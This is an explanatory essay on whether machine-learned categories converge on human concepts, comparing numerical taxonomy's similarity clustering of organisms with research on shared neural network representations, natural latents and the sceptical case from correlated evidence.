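# Do machine-learned categories converge on human concepts? The evidence from computer classification in biology and from neural networks

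## How computers came to classify organisms, and what convergence means

Two classifiers converge when they work separately and still sort things into the same groups. In the late 1950s a handful of biologists tried to achieve this by calculation. They recorded many traits for each organism, worked out how alike every pair of organisms was, and used a fixed rule to form the groups. They hoped that, with enough traits, any competent worker would get the same classification, regardless of personal taste. Researchers who study artificial neural networks (programs that learn from examples) now hope that well-trained networks, even from different teams with different data, come to represent the world in the same way as each other and as people. Whether they do matters for anyone who wants to teach human values to an AI, because people state their values in their own concepts, such as harm or consent,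 and a machine may divide the world differently.

### Three groups with one idea

Taxonomists, the biologists who name and classify organisms, learned their trade in the 1950s largely by apprenticeship. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, describes how hard it was to write the procedure down. In 1961 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson listed eight steps, from selecting specimens to naming the groups, but acknowledged "a good deal of overlapping, jumping, and backtracking" in practice. Two specialists on the same insects could follow different principles and publish different groups, and an outsider had little way to tell who was right. Some taxonomists were content with this and called their subject an art, according to West-Eberhard and Engel (2017) in *Charles D. Michener*, a memoir of a bee specialist who helped to change the field.

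Between June 1957 and July 1958, three groups working independently, five researchers in all, published the papers that founded numerical taxonomy. Keith Vernon, who interviewed four of the five for *The Founding of Numerical Taxonomy* (1988), explained the coincidence as a reaction by outsiders to the state of taxonomy, though some of the five were more clearly outsiders than others.

Arthur Cain was an Oxford zoologist who had spent years studying the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*, a species with few fossils, and he had come to distrust evolutionary classifications based on poor data. Geoffrey Harrison, a young anthropologist, took Cain's course while puzzling over the ancient human skulls from Mount Carmel. Anthropologists had no defensible way to decide which measurements of a skull were significant. Over several years the two men settled on a rule that avoided this problem. They would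 include any character (a recorded feature of an organism, such as wing length or the presence of hair) unless it was necessarily tied to one already on the list, and they would give every character the same weight.

Peter Sneath reached the same rule from medicine. As an army doctor in Malaya he had seen a rare human infection caused by *Chromobacterium*, a poorly known genus of soil and water bacteria. He later sorted thirty-eight strains into two broad groups and wondered whether they were two species. The textbooks gave some characters great importance and others none, with little reason for either. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Sneath (1986) recalled realising on a London bus that a character seems important because it goes along with many others, so there is no need to give it extra weight at the start. In 1957 he drew the conclusion that would annoy people most, which was that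 a biologist can classify organisms scientifically without knowing their evolutionary history.

Sneath did his first calculations by hand, then borrowed time on a computer at a nearby firm, Elliott Brothers. According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics* (2010), he suggested that readers without access to a computer could record each organism's data as transparent dots on a photographic negative and lay the negatives on top of one another.

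The remaining pair, Robert Sokal and Charles Michener, began with a bet. Sokal, a statistician by inclination with no special interest in taxonomy, had joined the entomology department at the University of Kansas, where his colleagues classified insects by eye. One lunchtime he bet that he could do it better with mathematics. F. James Rohlf and Douglas Futuyma, in their memoir of Sokal for the National Academy of Sciences (2024), call the suggestion rather rash, since he did not yet have a method. Michener, the department's authority on bees, accepted the bet and supplied data on 122 characters of 98 bee species that he had already classified in the traditional way. Comparing all 4,753 pairs of species on every character would take nearly 580,000 comparisons. Sokal had no computer, so he used tabulating machines and mechanical calculators.

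By Sterner's account, the result slightly improved on Michener's own classification, and Michener accepted it as an improvement. Sokal and Michener wrote that the method could "remove some of the subjective bias from taxonomy". The test was less demanding than it sounds, because Michener had provided the characters and helped judge the outcome. The two took a couple of years to notice that evolution had played no part in the calculation, and then disagreed about whether it should. Sokal wanted to analyze similarity alone, while Michener thought taxonomists must not let numbers separate them from the living animals.

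A virologist who knew Sneath put him in touch with Sokal, remarking that here was someone else mad enough to apply computers to taxonomy. Their joint book, *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963), proposed extending the local methods to all of biology. Numerical taxonomy classifies organisms by computing their similarities over many characters and clustering them. The book's boldest claim was that these similarities would approach stable values as more characters were included. Microbiologists adopted the approach readily, botanists less so, and zoologists only occasionally. When Paul Ehrlich, a former student of Michener's, predicted that museums would use computers, the curator of the Kansas insect museum said he would put off retiring to make sure Ehrlich was wrong.

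### Four animals and seven characters

Sokal and Sneath differed from Simpson mainly in forbidding backtracking. Each stage of their procedure uses only the output of the stage before. The taxonomist chooses the organisms, measures their characters and codes them in a table. Calculating a tree diagram from that table requires no knowledge of the organisms, so the same program can handle beetles or bacteria.

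A small invented case shows the working. Take four animals and seven yes-or-no characters.

| | Lives in water | Fins or flippers | Streamlined body | Lungs | Milk | Warm blood | Bony skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Salmon | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Dolphin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cow | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

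The next step needs a similarity coefficient, a formula that turns two rows of the table into one number for how alike the animals are. The simplest is the share of characters on which they match. (The statistician John Gower's *A General Coefficient of Similarity* (1971) extends this to characters that are not yes-or-no, by allowing partial matches and averaging over the characters that can be compared.) Shark and salmon match on every character except the skeleton, which in sharks is cartilage, so they score 6/7. Three of those six matches are characters that neither animal has. The right-hand column below gives the counts with "milk" deleted from the table.

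| Pair | Matches out of 7 | Matches out of 6, without milk |
|---|---|---|
| Shark and salmon | 6 | 5 |
| Salmon and dolphin | 4 | 4 |
| Dolphin and cow | 4 | 3 |
| Shark and dolphin | 3 | 3 |
| Salmon and cow | 1 | 1 |
| Shark and cow | 0 | 0 |

Clustering starts by joining the most similar pair, shark and salmon. Where does the dolphin go? The pair counts alone leave a tie, because the dolphin scores 4/7 with the salmon and 4/7 with the cow. But the salmon now belongs to a group, so the procedure needs a rule for the similarity between groups. West-Eberhard and Engel trace the standard one to Sokal and Michener's paper of 1958. Its name is a mouthful, the unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean (UPGMA), but it only takes the average over every pair with one member in each group:

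$$S(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}s(a,b)$$

Here *s(a,b)* is the similarity of two animals, and |*A*| and |*B*| are the numbers of animals in the two groups. The dolphin's similarity to the fish pair is 3.5/7, the average of 3/7 and 4/7. Its similarity to the cow is higher, at 4/7, so the dolphin joins the cow. The two pairs then join at 2/7, the average of the four similarities between animals in different pairs. A drawing of these joins, with each fork placed at its level of similarity, is called a phenogram.

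Removing milk, one of the seven characters, changes the result. Shark and salmon still join first, at 5/6. But the dolphin's score with the cow drops to 3/6, below its average of 3.5/6 with the two fish, so the dolphin now joins the fish and the cow joins last. A traditional zoologist would never have left milk out, or given it no more weight than a streamlined body. Sokal and Sneath could fairly have replied that nobody should classify anything on seven characters. Real studies used far more. A 1970 phenogram of gulls, built with the same averaging rule, used 51 measurements of the skeleton.

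### The three schools

That phenogram is one of two diagrams at the centre of *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees* (Kranke, 2024). The paper is about the three-sided quarrel that biologists now call the Systematist Wars, which ran from the mid-1960s into the 1980s.

Phenetics, a word coined by Cain, is the school of Sokal and Sneath. It classifies organisms by overall similarity alone, weighting characters equally and ignoring ancestry. Cladistics, which goes back to the German entomologist Willi Hennig, allows only groups that consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. Evolutionary taxonomy, the established approach of Simpson and the ornithologist Ernst Mayr, considered both ancestry and how far lineages had diverged, and left the weighting of characters to the expert.

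The four animals show how the schools differ. In phylogeny, the branching history of descent, the salmon is closer to the cow than to the shark, because salmon and cow share an ancestor that lived after the shark's line split off. A cladist therefore rejects any group that holds the two fish and leaves out the mammals. A pheneticist who relies on the seven characters accepts such a group. An evolutionary taxonomist can also keep the fish together, because mammals have changed so much since their ancestors left the water.

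The schools disagreed about what computers should be used to find, not about whether to use them. Cladists used computers too, and in 1965 Sokal himself, with his Kansas colleague Joseph Camin, published an early numerical method for estimating a phylogenetic tree. It relied on a form of parsimony, the preference for the tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes.

### From characters to features

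Sokal and Sneath remarked in 1963 that numerical taxonomy would work equally well on things other than organisms, including concepts. Neural networks have since made this practical, though their tables are produced differently.

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers. A photograph or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using adjustable weights, and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples so that the final output, such as a label for the photograph or the next word of the sentence, is right more often. Every layer produces its own list of numbers for the input, often thousands of entries long, and these internal numbers are the network's representation of the input.

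The shark's row in the table above is a similar list of values that represents an animal. But a taxonomist chose that table's columns and knows what each one means, whereas a network's columns are a by-product of training and have no labels.

Much interpretability research is an attempt to supply the labels. A feature is a unit or direction in the representation that responds to one recognisable property. A unit is a single position in the list. A direction is a fixed mixture of many positions, and its value is calculated by multiplying each number in the list by its share in the mixture and adding the results. If the total is high for pictures of furry things and low for everything else, researchers have found a feature for fur. They look for directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label.

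A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions in bulk. It is a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. It contains a dictionary of directions, usually many more of them than the larger network's layer has units, and it rewrites each representation *x* as a sum of a few dictionary entries:

$$x \approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The *d* terms are the directions in the dictionary, *b* is a constant, and each *f* is the strength of one entry for this input. Nearly all the *f* values are zero, because training favours few active entries as well as an accurate reconstruction of *x*. After training, a person or another AI model examines the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and names the entry according to their interpretation of those inputs. People also choose how large the dictionary should be and how few entries should be active, much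 as a numerical taxonomist had to choose characters and a coefficient before the objective part could begin.

Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features. Two networks can't be compared by matching unit numbers, because the hundredth unit in one has no particular connection with the hundredth unit in the other. One approach is to search for pairs of features, one from each network, that respond to the same inputs. Another is to make a similarity table for each network, like the ones taxonomists make for organisms. For example, researchers could show both networks pictures of a shark, a salmon, a dolphin and a cow, calculate the six pairwise similarities within each network, and check whether the two sets agree.

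### Three claims under one word

Suppose that two networks agree about the four animals. People who speak of convergence may mean only that machines agree with one another in this way. They may also mean that machines agree with people, or that either machines or people agree with the real structure of the world. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be very weak evidence for another.

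The animal example shows that agreement between machines, agreement with people and agreement with descent can occur separately. Two computers that run the clustering on the same table will produce identical phenograms. If milk is removed from both tables, the phenograms will again be identical, but with the dolphin among the fish. The machines agree perfectly in both cases because they use the same data and rule. The grouping without milk also matches how many people spoke for centuries, when whales and dolphins passed for fish, but it does not match descent. With milk included, the phenogram matches descent in pairing the dolphin with the cow, but its pairing of the shark with the salmon matches the everyday word "fish" instead. Since a single diagram can match biologists' classification in one grouping and everyday usage in another, a claim that machines agree with people should specify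 which people.

Agreement with the world is the hardest of the three to check, because it needs a standard that does not come from the classifiers. For organisms the obvious candidate is phylogeny, but the schools disagreed even about that. Kranke explains that for cladists a "natural" classification was one that reflected evolutionary relationships, whereas for pheneticists such as Sneath it was the one that held the most information and allowed the most predictions. Chairs and promises have no phylogeny that could serve as a standard. If the world has a single real structure, two classifiers that both captured it fully would agree with each other. But agreement between classifiers does not show that they have captured it, since they might agree because of a shared error or habit.

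There are three competing views of what convergence means. Realists hold that the world has its own divisions and that classifiers that are good enough and have seen enough will find them, so agreement is a sign that they have got something right. Sceptics attribute agreement to the data, senses and methods that classifiers share, and expect it to weaken as these diverge. Pluralists hold that many classifications of the same things are correct, each for its own purposes, so a machine whose categories differ from ours need not be mistaken.

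## The case that good classifiers find the world's own divisions

A realist has to explain why more evidence should lead separate researchers to the same groups, and why those groups should exist in the world and not just in the researchers' minds. Sokal and Sneath offered a statistical explanation in 1963.

### A sample of the genome

Biologists at the time could seldom read genes directly, so Sokal and Sneath treated measurable traits, such as those of a wing, as indirect evidence of them. They supposed that any two organisms have a true degree of resemblance, the proportion of their genetic information that matches, and that every inherited character provides some evidence of it. They broke characters down into yes-or-no units, the bits of information theory, and tentatively identified those bits with the genetic code. As Sterner describes it, classification then meant estimating an unknown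 proportion from a sample.

A taxonomist samples an organism's characters much as a pollster samples voters, and either sample can mislead if it is unrepresentative. Sokal and Sneath therefore needed a reason to think that the characters on a taxonomist's list were typical of the whole genome, and they found it in two hypotheses about heredity.

Under the nexus hypothesis, nearly every character depends on more than one gene, and most genes affect more than one character. A wing measurement therefore reflects many genes that also affect other parts of the animal. Under the nonspecificity hypothesis, no large class of genes works exclusively on one kind of character, such as anatomy or behaviour, or on one region of the body, such as the head. If there were a large class of head genes, a taxonomist who measured only heads would learn about those genes and miss the rest. Sokal and Sneath thought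 both hypotheses held in most cases, so they saw no prior reason to favour one character over another. Their case for equal weighting thus rested on a claim about genetics as well as on distrust of expert taste.

Their third premise was the matches asymptote hypothesis: as a taxonomist adds characters, the similarity coefficient becomes more stable. Any proportion estimated from a random sample behaves this way. Suppose that two bees truly match on a proportion *p* of everything one could compare, and that a taxonomist scores *n* characters drawn independently. The typical error in the measured similarity is

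$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true figure is 70%, the error is about 17 percentage points with seven characters, 4.6 points with a hundred and 1.4 points with a thousand. Deleting milk from a list of seven characters was enough to group the dolphin with the fish. Deleting one character from a list of several hundred can affect the grouping far less.

Sokal and Sneath argued that the sample of characters did not have to cover most of the genome, because what mattered was the relative differences between organisms, not the share of the genome behind them. They estimated that, under a simple model, even a hundred characters would probably reflect no more than 15% of the genome. A poll of a thousand people can work in a country of fifty million for much the same reason.

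Together, the three hypotheses imply a single classification. Suppose one taxonomist measures skulls and another measures wings. If genes are as unspecialised as Sokal and Sneath believed, both are sampling the same genome, so with long enough lists of measurements they will arrive at nearly the same similarity for every pair of species. If they then apply the same clustering rule, they will get the same tree, even if they work independently and hold different theories of evolution. The tree would also describe something outside their minds, because the proportion they both estimated existed before they measured it.

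The error formula also shows how the argument could fail, since adding characters reduces the error due to chance but does not correct a biased sample. If skulls and wings had largely separate genes, a taxonomist studying skulls and another studying wings would each reach stable figures, but the figures would differ. The matches asymptote hypothesis is therefore enough to explain stability, but explaining agreement between taxonomists also requires the two genetic hypotheses. Sokal and Sneath guarded against bias by recommending a broad variety of characters from across the life cycle. In Sterner's judgement, their genetic argument eventually proved insufficient, and nothing clear has replaced it.

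### Gilmour's test

Even a perfectly stable classification can be useless. Sokal and Sneath took their standard of quality from John Gilmour, a botanist whom Sneath had consulted while struggling to classify bacteria. In a 1940 essay, Gilmour applied to taxonomy the ideas of logical positivism, a philosophy that tied the meaning of scientific claims to observation. In his view, the taxonomist's job is to organize observations into a pattern that supports general predictions. A natural classification tries to use all the attributes of the things it groups and so serves a wide range of purposes, while an artificial one uses only a few attributes and serves a narrow range.

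A zoologist who knows that an unseen animal is a mammal can predict milk, hair, warm blood and three small bones in the middle ear, but one who knows only that it lives in water can infer little except that it can probably swim. Sokal and Sneath therefore held that the more statements one can make about a classification's groups, the more natural the classification is.

Gilmour's test measures how useful a classification is, and a strict positivist could stop there. A realist also asks why some groups keep supporting predictions about traits that weren't used to form them. If a zoologist forms a group from bones and teeth, and its members later turn out to have similar blood proteins, a shared cause is a better explanation than coincidence. This is probably the realist's best argument, because it doesn't depend on agreement between taxonomists. Two taxonomists with the same training may draw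 the same groups out of habit, but habit wouldn't explain why the members' proteins are similar.

It is unclear whether the phenetic procedure produces the most predictive groups. Sneath was confident in 1957 that feeding all the data into a calculating machine, with equal weights, would in theory give the best classification those data allowed. Sterner finds this part of the case vaguer than the statistics. Using many characters equally seemed more informative than using a few, but Sokal and Sneath never showed that their method maximised the number of predictions. Scholars also still dispute whether one classification can serve every purpose. In an example from Gnoli (2025), rice and bamboo fall into different groups in biology, agriculture and economics.

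Gilmour's idea also had a connection with neural computing. Heywood (1989), in *Nature and natural classification*, suggested relating classification to how the human brain perceives pattern in nature, and considered then-recent work on neural computers in that light.

### Features that keep turning up

The modern realist case began with researchers studying neural networks almost one unit at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on thousands of hours of this work on networks that label photographs. Its universality claim is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

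One of their circuits detects curves. A unit that responds to a large curve takes its input from earlier units that respond to short ones, and the strong positive weights between them are laid out along a curve. At each point on that curve, a short piece at the right angle increases the later unit's response. In its full form, the claim is that separately trained networks respond to the same features and compute those responses in the same way.

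Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found curve detectors in four well-known vision networks of different designs. In the same four they found units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth blur on the other, which help to locate the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. These units are more interesting because nobody had thought to look for them. Researchers looking for curves might see them everywhere, but their expectations are less likely to explain an unplanned discovery in all four networks. Both kinds of detector also appeared in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. Curve detectors probably exist in animal brains too, and Olah and colleagues thought that finding a feature in a network before biologists discovered it in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

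"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claim that different networks learn similar features speculative, and the evidence for it anecdotal. It compares its position to that of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, of which two survive and one was badly wrong. It also warns that a unit for fur texture in one network and a unit for dogs' bodies in another would respond to many of the same pictures without being the same feature.

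They thought much depended on the answer. If every species had cells with entirely different parts, there would be little point in a general science of cells. If universality is true in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for the same entries in every network. Later results are mixed. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* found that a few hundred shared features could account for most of the computation in pairs of vision models, while *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* found that different families of language models use different circuits to compare numbers.

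Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extend this hope beyond single features. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they cite representations shared across models as one reason to expect a theory of neural networks that resembles physics. They compare these shared representations to the regularities that physicists find in very different materials near a change of state.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

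Networks could also agree on the overall pattern of similarities even if no single feature matched. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared networks by their similarity tables and proposed that networks with different goals and kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Huh and colleagues treat photographs and sentences as shadows of the same events, and conjecture that networks trained on either will recover something about the events themselves. They relate the idea to convergent realism, the philosophical view that science is converging on the truth.

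"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to tell sharks from cows can rely on the colour of the background. This fails once it must also tell sharks from dolphins, since both appear against the sea. Further tasks, such as judging an animal's posture or matching it to a caption, rule out more shortcuts. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet involves a huge number of tasks, so few representations should be good at all of them.

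Another reason networks may converge as they grow is that larger networks can express more functions. If there is a best representation for the training goal, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may learn different approximations. But extra capacity could equally let a network fit the data just as well with a complicated representation that other networks don't share. Huh and colleagues therefore also appeal to a simplicity bias. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data even without explicit pressure to do so, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

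Simplicity supports realism less directly than the other two pressures. If all deep networks are biased toward the same simple solutions, they will converge whether or not the world is simple. Huh and colleagues connect this bias to the world by suggesting that the fundamental laws of nature may also be simple functions.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" describes an idealised world to explain what the networks might be converging on. This world is a sequence of separate events. Each event produces one observation, such as an image or a sentence, and no two events produce the same observation. The network is a contrastive learner, which means that it learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. It scores a pair by multiplying the two representations entry by entry and adding up the results.

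What is the ideal score? By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair really occurred together depend on how much more often the two observations appear close together than they would by chance. The logarithm of that ratio is their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here *P(a,b)* is the probability of drawing *a* and *b* together as a nearby pair, and *P(a)* and *P(b)* are their separate probabilities. Suppose that fins make up one observation in a hundred overall but one in five of those near a shark. The ratio is 20, and the PMI is about 3 with natural logarithms. Unrelated observations have a PMI of zero, and things that avoid each other have a negative one. Huh and colleagues show that, if the world is smooth enough, a contrastive learner with sufficient data and good training arrives at

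$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c$$

where *f* turns an observation into its representation, the angle brackets stand for the multiply-and-add score, and *c* is a constant. In other words, the network's similarities become a table of which things go together.

Because images correspond one-to-one with events, two images occur together exactly as often as the corresponding events do. The same holds for sentences. A network trained only on images and a network trained only on text must therefore end up with the same table, up to a constant, and it is also the table for the events. Huh and colleagues tested this on real data by working out similarities between colours from how often they appear together in photographs, and comparing them with similarities from language models. Both gave roughly the layout that people perceive, with similar colours close together.

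The argument depends mainly on the one-to-one assumption. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this assumption makes the PMI table identical for every kind of data. But real photographs and sentences leave things out. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech, or how words could convey a total solar eclipse. They suggest a weaker version, in which two networks agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information and their capacity allows. In their measurements, agreement between language and vision models rose with the models' ability, but only to 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1.

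Even if the assumption held, we would still have to ask what the result proves. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, on which models share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from a strong one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. The mathematics favours the modest reading. Which events go together is a fact about the world, and Gilmour would have approved of a table recording it, since the table supports many predictions. But the table does not mark where one kind of thing stops and another starts, so someone still has to draw the groups.

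### Summaries that carry far

John Wentworth, who studies how to make AI systems do what people want, has tried to explain where the groups come from. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. Nearly all the other detail is lost in noise before it can affect anything else. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that most physical systems are like this, so a short summary of one part captures whatever about it matters far away. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people use in everyday thought, and a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

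In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes natural abstractions as the information relevant to many different things in many different places. This is close to Gilmour's test, and it gives learners with different aims a reason to agree, because information that matters in many places is likely to matter whatever a learner's aim. Not every learner needs every abstraction, and islanders near the equator may never need the idea of snow. But Wentworth expects natural abstractions to be spaced well apart, so two people who both have an intuitive idea of snow won't have very slightly different ones. Such spacing would help explain how people learn a word from a handful of examples.

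Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this into mathematics. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Take two observations, *X₁* and *X₂*, and a latent variable Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, *X₁* gives no further information about *X₂*: $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
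- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough to work out Λ without the other: $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$.

Suppose each box holds two beetles of the same species, red in half the boxes and blue in the other half. Every beetle also has a single spot, placed on the left or right at random. The chance that any given beetle is red with a left spot is 1/4. If the beetles were paired at random, both would fit that description in 1/16 of boxes. Because their colours always match, both fit it in 1/8.

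Colour is a natural latent here because it meets two conditions. First, it mediates between the two beetles in a box, meaning that once we know the colour, one beetle tells us nothing more about the other. Among red boxes, each beetle has a left spot half the time, and both do in a quarter of boxes, as they would if the spots were unrelated. Second, colour is redundant, meaning that we can learn it from either beetle alone. Other summaries fail one condition or the other.

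| Summary of the box | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | no | yes |
| Colour | yes | yes |
| Colour and the first beetle's spot | yes | no |

Suppose that Alice summarises each box by colour, while Bob uses some other latent variable that also mediates. Alice can be sure of finding her concept in Bob's, because his variable must determine the colour, whatever else it includes. If it didn't, the two beetles would still match in colour more often than by chance, even given his variable, so it would not mediate.

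Wentworth and Lorell prove this in general, along with the converse. If Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X₁* and *X₂*, and each one's latent variable mediates between the two, then Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. The converse holds because Bob might use a complete description of either beetle as his latent variable. A complete description of the first mediates trivially, because someone who already knows everything about that beetle learns nothing more from seeing it, and the same is true of the second. Alice cannot rule out either choice, so she can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's only if she could recover it from each beetle alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

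The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. Knowing the majority in one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a single fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

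The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they observe into parts. A natural latent must also exist, and often there isn't one. The heights of mothers and daughters are related, for example, but no quantity that accounts for the relation can be determined exactly from either height alone. Even when the guarantee holds, Bob's latent variable may determine Alice's through a function so complicated that she would never find it.

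The theorem also does not show that human concepts are natural latents. That is an empirical claim, as Wentworth said in 2021, and Wentworth and Lorell's evidence for it is indirect. They argue that babies learn words from very few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. They also point out that researchers find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes graft parts of different networks together.

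Some concepts look more likely than others to be natural latents. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* proposes the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. But *A Test Suite for Concepts* observes that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, dogs, coins and trees as examples, and rarely deals with friendship, loyalty or goodness. A reader of Wentworth's 2021 post similarly objected that an idea like justice, unlike the idea of a tree, may depend heavily on human instincts and their evolutionary history.

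### Old premises in new machines

Wentworth and Lorell also give the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between two batches of rolls, and their reasoning fits Sokal and Sneath's bees fairly well. Each character is like a toss of a coin that comes up "match" or "no match", and the coin's bias is the true resemblance between two species. Two taxonomists with separate lists of characters have each tossed the coin many times, so each can work out nearly the same bias. This assumes that both lists reflect the same resemblance, and the nexus and nonspecificity hypotheses were the reasons for believing that they did.

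For neural networks, broad training data takes the place of randomly sampled characters. Huh and colleagues argue that a model that keeps improving on a growing body of data also gets better at capturing the reality that produced the data. They assume that observations correspond one-to-one with events, which serves the same purpose as nonspecificity. If pictures and sentences both carry everything about an event, it doesn't matter which a network sees, just as it wasn't supposed to matter whether a taxonomist measured skulls or wings. Scale takes the place of a longer list of characters, but it includes the network's capacity as well as the amount of data, whereas Sokal and Sneath's clustering rule stayed the same however many characters they fed it.

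The newer argument shares the older one's premises and therefore its weakness. A billion captioned photographs will give very stable statistics about the things people photograph and caption, but a billion more of the same kind won't correct for what they leave out. Huh and colleagues concede this when they predict fewer false outputs only if the training data are diverse enough and lose little information.

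In one respect, though, the case is stronger for neural networks than for numerical taxonomy. Sokal and Sneath fixed equal weights in advance and trusted that the resulting groups would be predictive, whereas a network's weights come from training that rewards prediction. Pheneticists could apply Gilmour's test of predictiveness only after they had built a tree, but a network that learns by predicting is trained on something close to that test.

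## The case that agreement comes from shared data, senses and methods

Two networks that learn by predicting may agree because each has found something in the world, or because both were trained on the same photographs. Sceptics accept most of the agreement that realists report, but attribute it to the networks' shared data and methods. They argue that agreement is evidence of a real division only to the extent that the classifiers could have made errors independently. They add that today's networks share so much text, so many photographs and such similar designs and training goals that they could easily make the same errors. If both points are right, agreement among a hundred networks may be little stronger evidence than the result from one.

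### Witnesses who copy

Suppose two naturalists each report whether the beetles in a wood belong to one species or two. When there are two, each naturalist reports two species 50% of the time. When there is only one, each mistakenly reports two 10% of the time. A report of two species is therefore evidence that there are two, because it is five times as likely when there are two as when there is one.

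If the naturalists work separately, both will report two species in 1/4 of the cases where there are two, and in 1/100 of the cases where there is one. Their agreement therefore favours two species over one by 25 to 1. But if one copies the other's notebook, both will report two species in 1/2 of the cases where there are two, and in 1/10 of the cases where there is one. Their agreement then favours two species by only 5 to 1, and more copies would not change that ratio. Someone who began by thinking one and two species equally likely should be 96% confident that there are two after two separate reports, but only 83% confident after a report and its copy.

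Even occasional copying does a lot of damage:

| How often one naturalist copies the other | Odds in favour when both report two species |
|---|---|
| Never | 25 to 1 |
| One time in ten | about 14 to 1 |
| Half the time | about 7 to 1 |
| Always | 5 to 1 |

Naturalists who work separately rarely make the same mistake, so a little copying greatly increases the number of false agreements.

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) gives the general condition for multiplying the odds, which has the same form as the mediation condition for natural latents. The number of species must explain all of the correlation between the reports, with none of it due to a shared notebook.

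In the philosophy of science, robustness analysis is the search for results that hold when the method changes. The biologist Richard Levins recommended it in 1966 for mathematical models, all of which contain false simplifications. If several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. In Levins's phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to instruments, experiments and the senses, and warned that it fails when the methods are not independent of one another.

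Wimsatt's main example concerns group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all of them predicted that it would seldom matter. This agreement was more impressive because some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade then examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of the five. The models agreed because of these shared assumptions, even though they differed in most of their others.

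Shared laboratory methods can mislead in the same way. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes saw a new structure inside bacteria and named it the mesosome. Others purified it and spent years trying to find out what it did. Most biologists now think sample preparation created it. Stegenga and Menon compare this with a case from 1944, in which Oswald Avery and two colleagues offered six kinds of evidence that genes are made of DNA. Critics pointed out that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained a little protein. Avery's conclusion was correct, even though this criticism of his evidence was sound.

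When classifiers share a source, their agreement adds less support than it seems to, but their conclusion may still be true. Some shared assumptions are also unlikely to cause shared errors. Two microscopes may both rely on the wave theory of light, for example, but nobody seriously doubts that theory. A sceptic about neural networks therefore has to identify something they share that could plausibly mislead them. The sceptic's argument also applies only to agreement, so it does not answer the realist's other argument, that some groups predict traits that were not used to form them.

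### What the networks share

Photographs are a plausible source of the agreement. People take them, mostly of things that interest people, with cameras that record roughly the light that human eyes can see. People also write about the same things, so if an image network and a language network represent cars in similar ways, both have learned from what people recorded about cars. Most of the networks also belong to one of two families of design, which may add to the agreement.

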